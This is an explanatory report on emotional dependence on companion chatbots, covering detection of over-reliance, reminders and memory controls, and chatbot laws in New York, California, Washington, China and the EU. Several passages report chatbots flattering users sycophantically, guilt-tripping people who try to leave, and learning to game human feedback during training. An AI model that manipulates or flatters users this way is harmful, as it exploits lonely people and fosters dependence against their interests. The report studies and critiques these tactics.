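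The scores would be lower in a real app because the researchers made one in five test messages a true case. Emotional dependence actually appeared in about 1.4% of users' messages. Suppose a detector had precision and recall of 0.78 in the test, close to the best F1 score for this sign. It would wrongly flag about 5.5% of the other messages. At the real frequency, its precision would be

$$\frac{0.014 \times 0.78}{0.014 \times 0.78 + 0.986 \times 0.055} \approx 0.17$$

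so about five out of six flags would be wrong. The real figure might be better, because half of the negative test messages showed a different sign of over-reliance and were probably harder to tell apart. On the other hand, the detector could read up to five messages that came after the one it was judging. An app that wanted to respond immediately would not have those.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding mildly to repeated patterns rather than drastically to a single message. If a user keeps deferring to the chatbot, it could ask what they think before giving advice. Cutting off access or alerting someone else would need much stronger evidence. They also warn that detecting these patterns requires surveillance of intimate conversations, and that a company could use the results to increase engagement. For example, it could use a list of its most attached users to sell them more.

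In May 2026, OpenAI said its method for recognising risks that emerge across conversations covered only self-harm and harm to others. Emotional reliance also develops across conversations, so the method would be well suited to detecting it if the false alarms were manageable.

### Reminders, time limits and memory controls

The simplest reminder tells users that the chatbot is not human. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed Character.AI users, recommend making this explicit in any app that encourages people to confide. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo oppose mandatory reminders, arguing that they will do little for people who knowingly chose to talk to a chatbot (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, 2026).

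They also fear that reminders could make isolated people feel worse. According to The Independent, a reminder would tell someone already upset that their confidant is fundamentally separate from them. In one conversation from Nguyen and colleagues' study, a woman wrote that venting to an AI made her sad because it felt as though she had nobody else. She had that thought without any reminder, but a notice in the middle of a crisis could prompt it in others.

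Their paper is an opinion piece, so it does not show how often reminders cause distress. Their doubts about whether reminders work fit the earlier evidence that people grow attached to chatbots they know are not human. But people can know this without keeping it in mind. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026), a two-week diary study with interviews, followed 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support. Warm, personalised language seemed to discourage them from remembering that they were talking to a machine.

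The timing and wording of reminders may therefore matter more than their frequency. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study the best phrasing and the effect on emotional dependence. A trial could randomly assign users to get a reminder at the start, reminders during the chat, or none, and record their distress and later use. Yun and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation of what the chatbot is doing. This would avoid unwelcome interruptions, but the most absorbed users may never ask.

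OpenAI has added gentle suggestions to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, but its announcement gave no figures on whether people stopped. Character.AI briefly had a two-hour limit for teenagers, but too many other changes happened at the same time to isolate its effect. In the closest trial, ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely after giving up AI for two weeks. That was a complete break, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a nightly limit on Replika. People can also ignore a suggestion or move to another app.

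Giving users control over a companion's memory might also help. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of Reddit accounts relevant to teenagers, recommends letting users inspect, correct, delete, transfer, pause or reset what a companion has stored about them. Some of the accounts described distress after a companion's memory changed, so users should make these changes themselves. Memory made little difference to attachment in the month-long steering trial, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a user profile made them more sycophantic. Deleting a profile may therefore reduce flattery more than it reduces attachment. Companies have a reason to resist letting users transfer their history, because it would make leaving easier.

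Chatbots can also encourage users to contact other people. OpenAI trains for this response, but it can go wrong when no help is available. When her chatbot told one woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study to see a therapist, she replied that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A suggestion might work better if it were specific and free, such as calling the sister whom the user mentioned last week. In the trial with first-semester students, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, but texting a chatbot did not. An app could therefore go further and introduce willing users to each other, although it would then have to protect them from abuse.

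The best experimental evidence for an interface change is about how chatbots respond when users say goodbye. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people left much sooner after a neutral farewell from the chatbot than after a guilt trip or a teasing hint. A company can remove those tactics without monitoring anyone or interrupting a conversation that the user wants to continue.

### Warmth, choice and sudden changes

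Pulipaka and colleagues showed with their instructions that developers can reduce flattery without removing kindness. This matters because many users want warmth, and a colder chatbot could drive away people it helps. But many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot, so a company that made its product more honest might lose some of them to a rival.

Another objection is that adults are entitled to choose their own company. Some people benefit from choosing a chatbot. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that the confidence users gained with chatbots often carried over to their dealings with people. About a third of users also described negative effects, including shame about the relationship. A warning that treats their attachment as a disorder could make that shame worse. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of over-reliance includes assumptions about how people should seek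 support, and that these assumptions may burden people with few alternatives the most.

Kirk and colleagues point out that the chatbot may have shaped the preference it now satisfies, which complicates this objection. Friends and spouses shape our preferences too, so influence alone cannot justify overriding someone's choice. It matters more whether the person can see the influence and refuse it. Many people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought the flattering chatbot was objective, so they had not knowingly chosen flattery. Respect for autonomy is therefore a good reason to let adults keep a relationship they value, but it does little to justify hidden flattery or guilt trips. It also supports giving users a reliable way to turn flattery off.

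Sudden changes can also cause harm. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users of the companion app Soulmate reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after it shut down. Replika users reacted similarly when their companions' replies turned cold, and so did some people who lost access to GPT-4o. In the conversations Nguyen and colleagues studied, one user told a companion that it no longer sent gifts, flowers and poems, and wondered whether it still cared.

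These reactions are a reason to change products carefully, but they do not justify keeping a harmful design, because the number of attached users will keep growing. A company could start new users on a less flattering version, since they would not be attached to the old one. It could give existing users notice, let them save their conversations and use steering to reduce the flattery in small steps. A trial could compare this gradual approach with an abrupt change and measure distress for several weeks afterwards, including among people who leave the app.

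## Laws on companion chatbots

A company that adopts a safeguard voluntarily can drop it when it drives away too many users. Laws can make safeguards compulsory, but most laws on companion chatbots mainly require companies to tell users that the chatbot is not human and to respond when someone mentions suicide. Few restrict flattery, guilt trips or training for engagement.

### New York

New York passed the first American law specifically on chatbots as part of its 2025 budget. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. To count as an "AI companion", a system must remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep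 up a dialogue about personal matters.

Replika fits this definition well. ChatGPT may not, because the law excludes products primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company could also argue that the law doesn't cover a chatbot that never asks unprompted questions about feelings, however much it flatters users.

Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

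The notices address the fourth link, between a chatbot's behaviour and dependence. State assembly member Alex Bores argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. There is little evidence that reminders do this, and few people will see the one shown every three hours. Even Character.AI's average user, who spends two hours a day or less on the app, would see only the opening notice.

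### California, and the limit on rewards that it dropped

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because many people use it for other purposes.

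Every operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish the details. Operators have to tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

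Users who are injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has drawn attention because the claims could be large. If 10,000 teenagers could each show an injury from one missed notice, the company would owe at least $10 million.

Early drafts of SB 243 went much further than the enacted law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement. The duty was still in the July 2025 version, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), which also warns about sycophancy at length. A later committee analysis by the California Legislature still mentions a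 ban on reward systems that foster addictive engagement. Legislators had removed these limits by the version of 4 September, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), and the enacted law doesn't include them either.

This was the only part of SB 243 that clearly addressed the third link, companies' optimisation for what users reward. It would probably have applied to Chai's method of selecting replies that kept people talking. But a ban on encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates" could also have applied to a company that made its chatbot funnier or more useful. The ban on unpredictable rewards was narrower but would have done little about flattery, because a sycophantic chatbot predictably rewards nearly every message.

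Other amendments weakened the bill further by removing the three-hourly reminders for adults, replacing independent audits with self-reporting, and exempting many smart speakers and video game characters. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support, calling the bill "little more than value signaling".

A less noticed change affects what the public will learn. The July version would have made companies report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. From July 2027, they must instead report their protocols and how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at detecting it.

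### The state laws of 2026

State legislators proposed around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Ten of the 16 have specific provisions for minors. One reason is that a presidential executive order discourages burdensome state AI laws but makes an exception for child safety. The order also created a Department of Justice task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money, according to Nelson Mullins.

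Many of the bills copied SB 243's notices and crisis protocols, but some restored the kind of limit that California had dropped. Washington's House Bill 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is among the strongest. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when a user is a minor. These include excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use, and simulated loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave. The attorney general and injured users can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

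Washington's list closely matches the evidence, covering emotional sycophancy and most of the goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Adults get no such protection, although they took part in nearly all the experiments on those tactics. The word "designed" may also cause trouble, because a company can say that its chatbot learned to praise people during training and nobody designed it to.

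A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have required operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. Legislators sent the bill for further study. The false alarms that Nguyen and colleagues' detector would raise suggest that the bill's requirement would be hard to meet.

### China's draft and final rules

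China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like interactive AI in December 2025. The draft covered AI that simulates human personality and engages in "emotional interaction", which could describe almost any chatbot (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions*). The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

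| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with exclusions for work, education and customer service |
| Clear risk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The company intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent needed | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
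| Minors | Guardian must consent to emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other services under 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |

The final rules are easier on companies in most respects but stricter about minors. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had criticized the human takeover, pointing out that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could make a crisis worse. The draft's consent rule would have let users withhold the kind of data that Chai used to train its reward models. Under the final rules, a company may still be able to train on the fact that someone kept chatting, if the data do not count as sensitive.

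Several of the final provisions concern dependence. Article 8 prohibits excessively pandering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the rules. This comes closer than any American law to a general ban on emotional sycophancy for adults. But the article puts all three in a single clause. If regulators must prove all of them, a company could pander to users excessively without violating the article, unless regulators also proved the other two.

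Article 10 forbids companies from making it a goal of the service to addict users, control them psychologically or replace social contact. This addresses the third link, but it would not cover a firm that unintentionally made people dependent by choosing models that bring users back daily.

Article 19 is easier to enforce. It requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it to keep them there by continuing the conversation. An inspector could test this in minutes by saying goodbye to the chatbot, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

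Article 18 requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. This applies to all users, although Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes it as a measure for over-reliant users. Users who show signs of dependence must also get a pop-up or similar notice saying that the content comes from AI.

In China, services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit a safety assessment that covers how long people use the product. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the largest fine, for violations that harm someone's life or health, at about $30,000. New York can seek that much for two days of violations. Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service, which threatens ByteDance or Alibaba much more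 than the fine does.

### How Chinese companies and users responded

Several large companies shut their companion features instead of adapting them. Tencent removed its feature from the Yuanbao chatbot in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that ByteDance's Doubao gave users 12 days' notice that it would take its custom characters offline on 15 July. Alibaba's Qwen gave six days' notice before removing its human-like characters, and its users lost access to their previous conversations. Doubao attributed its decision to "product function adjustments", but given the timing, the rules were almost certainly the main reason.

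The closures affected adults as well as children, although the rules ban virtual partners only for minors. Companies may have decided that checking ages, detecting dependence and filing assessments would cost more than the features earned.

ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. Other users complained to the authorities or uploaded their chat histories to other apps to recreate their companions. Rules meant to prevent dependence caused the same kind of abrupt loss that had distressed Replika users in 2023. The rules require advance notice of a closure where possible, but set no minimum notice period.

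ByteDance directed users to its sister app Maoxiang, which specialises in AI characters. Sixth Tone reports that several other chatbots gained users from Doubao and Qwen and began checking identity documents. Many users therefore moved from a general-purpose chatbot to one built around characters, where they may chat more or less than before. The closures suggest that companies take the rules seriously, but they don't show that anyone has become less lonely or dependent.

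Chinese officials had reason for concern. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. The figure may overstate how many have a lasting preference for AI, since a teenager might agree with such a statement after one bad day at school.

### The European Union and Italy

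The European Union has no law specifically on companion chatbots, but two parts of its AI Act apply to them. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI that harmfully exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

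Under European Commission guidance, a system can be manipulative even if nobody intended it, for example because it learned to game human feedback during training. That makes Article 5 better suited than China's Article 10 to the behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiments. But Article 5 requires significant harm. A guilt trip that keeps someone chatting for another minute would not qualify, and harm from months of flattery would be difficult to prove. The list of vulnerabilities also omits loneliness, although a lawyer could argue that severe isolation counts as a social situation.

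Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. One notice at the first interaction is enough. Replika's users already know that it is an AI, so the rule changes little for them.

Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika in 2023 and, in a decision announced in May 2025, fined its maker, Luka, €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had explained its practices poorly and had failed to check ages. The fine equals roughly 80,000 of Replika's $70 annual subscriptions, a substantial sum for a small company. Relying on data protection law let the authority act years before companion laws existed, but meant that it did not rule on whether the app made people dependent.

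### The US federal government

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots. JCOTS says the FTC wanted to know how companies evaluate safety, limit harm to children and teenagers, and warn users and parents. The agency also asked how the companies make money from engagement.

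Answers to that last question could reveal more about the third link than any companion law has so far, because the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal records. The inquiry itself imposes no duties, and Luka, the maker of Replika, did not receive an order.

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, according to JCOTS. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks for all users. The SAFE BOTs Act would require notices, break reminders and crisis policies for minors, and would not fund new restrictions on adult products. It would also override state laws on the same matters and order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. The KIDS Act, a broader bill on children's internet use with similar chatbot provisions, had passed the House. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

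### How the rules compare

| Law | Notice that it is AI | Suicide risk | Minors | Engagement and dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Daily, then every three hours | Detect and refer | No separate rules | No limits |
| California | If a user could be misled; always for known minors | Published protocol and referrals | Break reminders; limits on sexual content | Limit dropped from drafts |
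| Washington | At the start and at intervals | Protocol and referrals | Extra protections | Bans manipulative techniques for minors |
| China | Always, with extra notices for dependent users | Intervene and alert a contact | No virtual partners or relatives | Bans excessive pandering and obstructing exit |
| European Union | Unless obvious | No specific duty | Bans harmful exploitation of age | Bans manipulation that causes significant harm |

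Disclosure and crisis rules are the most common, probably because they are cheap to implement and don't require other changes to the product. Crisis rules address the most serious harm, but they apply only after someone is in danger. Bans for minors keep all minors away from the product, whether or not they are lonely. None of these laws is designed to reduce adult loneliness itself.

辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's draft with the New York and California laws. 辛 argues that the American laws let adults decide what relationship they want with AI and intervene only in extreme cases, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the product's values. Washington's law is a partial exception to this contrast, since it restricts a chatbot's emotional behaviour, though only towards minors.

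### Vague definitions

TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that California's definition was too broad. It asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview meets a user's "social needs". The question is fair, but a narrow definition covers too little. JCOTS warns that the long lists of exemptions in the state laws may exclude mainstream chatbots.

Rules could apply to certain conversations instead of certain products. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by the Chinese legal scholar Hong Yanqing, who would count a conversation as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the system recognises emotions, it changes its replies based on what it recognises, and it uses a structured empathetic style. These criteria are more precise than "social needs", but a homework assistant that detected a pupil's frustration and softened its answer would meet two of them.

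In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise China's final rules for defining terms loosely and failing to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. They also argue that the rules identify vulnerable people too crudely, and recommend considering mental state. Mental state would fit the hypothesis about lonely users better than age does, but assessing it would require companies to monitor people even more intrusively.

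### Free speech

Companies could challenge these laws by arguing, as Character.AI did in Megan Garcia's case, that a chatbot's output is protected speech and that users have a right to receive it. JCOTS considered it too early to say whether companies would do so.

This objection applies more strongly to rules on engagement design than to notices, because a ban on excessive praise restricts what the chatbot may write, while a notice adds one true fact to the conversation. JCOTS recommends that legislators target design features instead of content. That distinction is easy to apply to a push notification or a blocked exit, but harder to apply to flattery, which is both a design feature and content.

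### Age checks and privacy

California's duties towards minors apply only when an operator knows a user's age, and the Tech Oversight Project argued that companies can easily avoid knowing. Strict age checks would close that gap, but adults would also have to prove their age, often with an identity document. An app might then hold a person's name alongside things they have told nobody else. Such records can be sold, as Character.AI's user data was.

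China's rules carry the same risk. They require companies to protect privacy, but also to identify minors and notice signs of dependence, which companies cannot do without analysing users or their conversations. If a company misjudges a user, a pop-up is only a nuisance, but a call to an emergency contact could reveal a private conversation to the person the user was complaining about.

### Loss of support for isolated people

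Some people lose real comfort when a companion chatbot disappears. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer quoted by ABC News, had relied on AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. A therapist interviewed by TechRadar said that "being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful."

This objection is strong against rules that cause companies to close their services, but weak against rules that ban particular tactics. A lonely user loses nothing of value if the chatbot doesn't plead with them to stay. The objection is moderately strong against limits on flattery, because some users would miss the reassurance.

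### Acting before the evidence is complete

JCOTS accepts there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population, but it still recommends legislation. It argues that lawmakers waited too long for conclusive research on social media while companies kept the relevant data to themselves. That is a good argument for compulsory reporting, which would improve the evidence whatever the findings, but it is less persuasive for untested restrictions, since the closures in China caused distress without any proof of a benefit.

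Enforcement may also be weak. JCOTS notes that state attorneys general are often understaffed and that no technical agency exists to clarify phrases such as "reasonable efforts". California's first reports will not cover loneliness, dependence or time spent with friends.

Researchers could use Washington's law to measure some of these outcomes. They could survey teenagers there and in a state without such a law before and after January 2027, and audit how the same apps respond in each state when users say goodbye. If companies make the change nationwide, comparing the two states would not show the law's effect, but the audits would still show whether the apps had stopped guilt-tripping users who try to leave.
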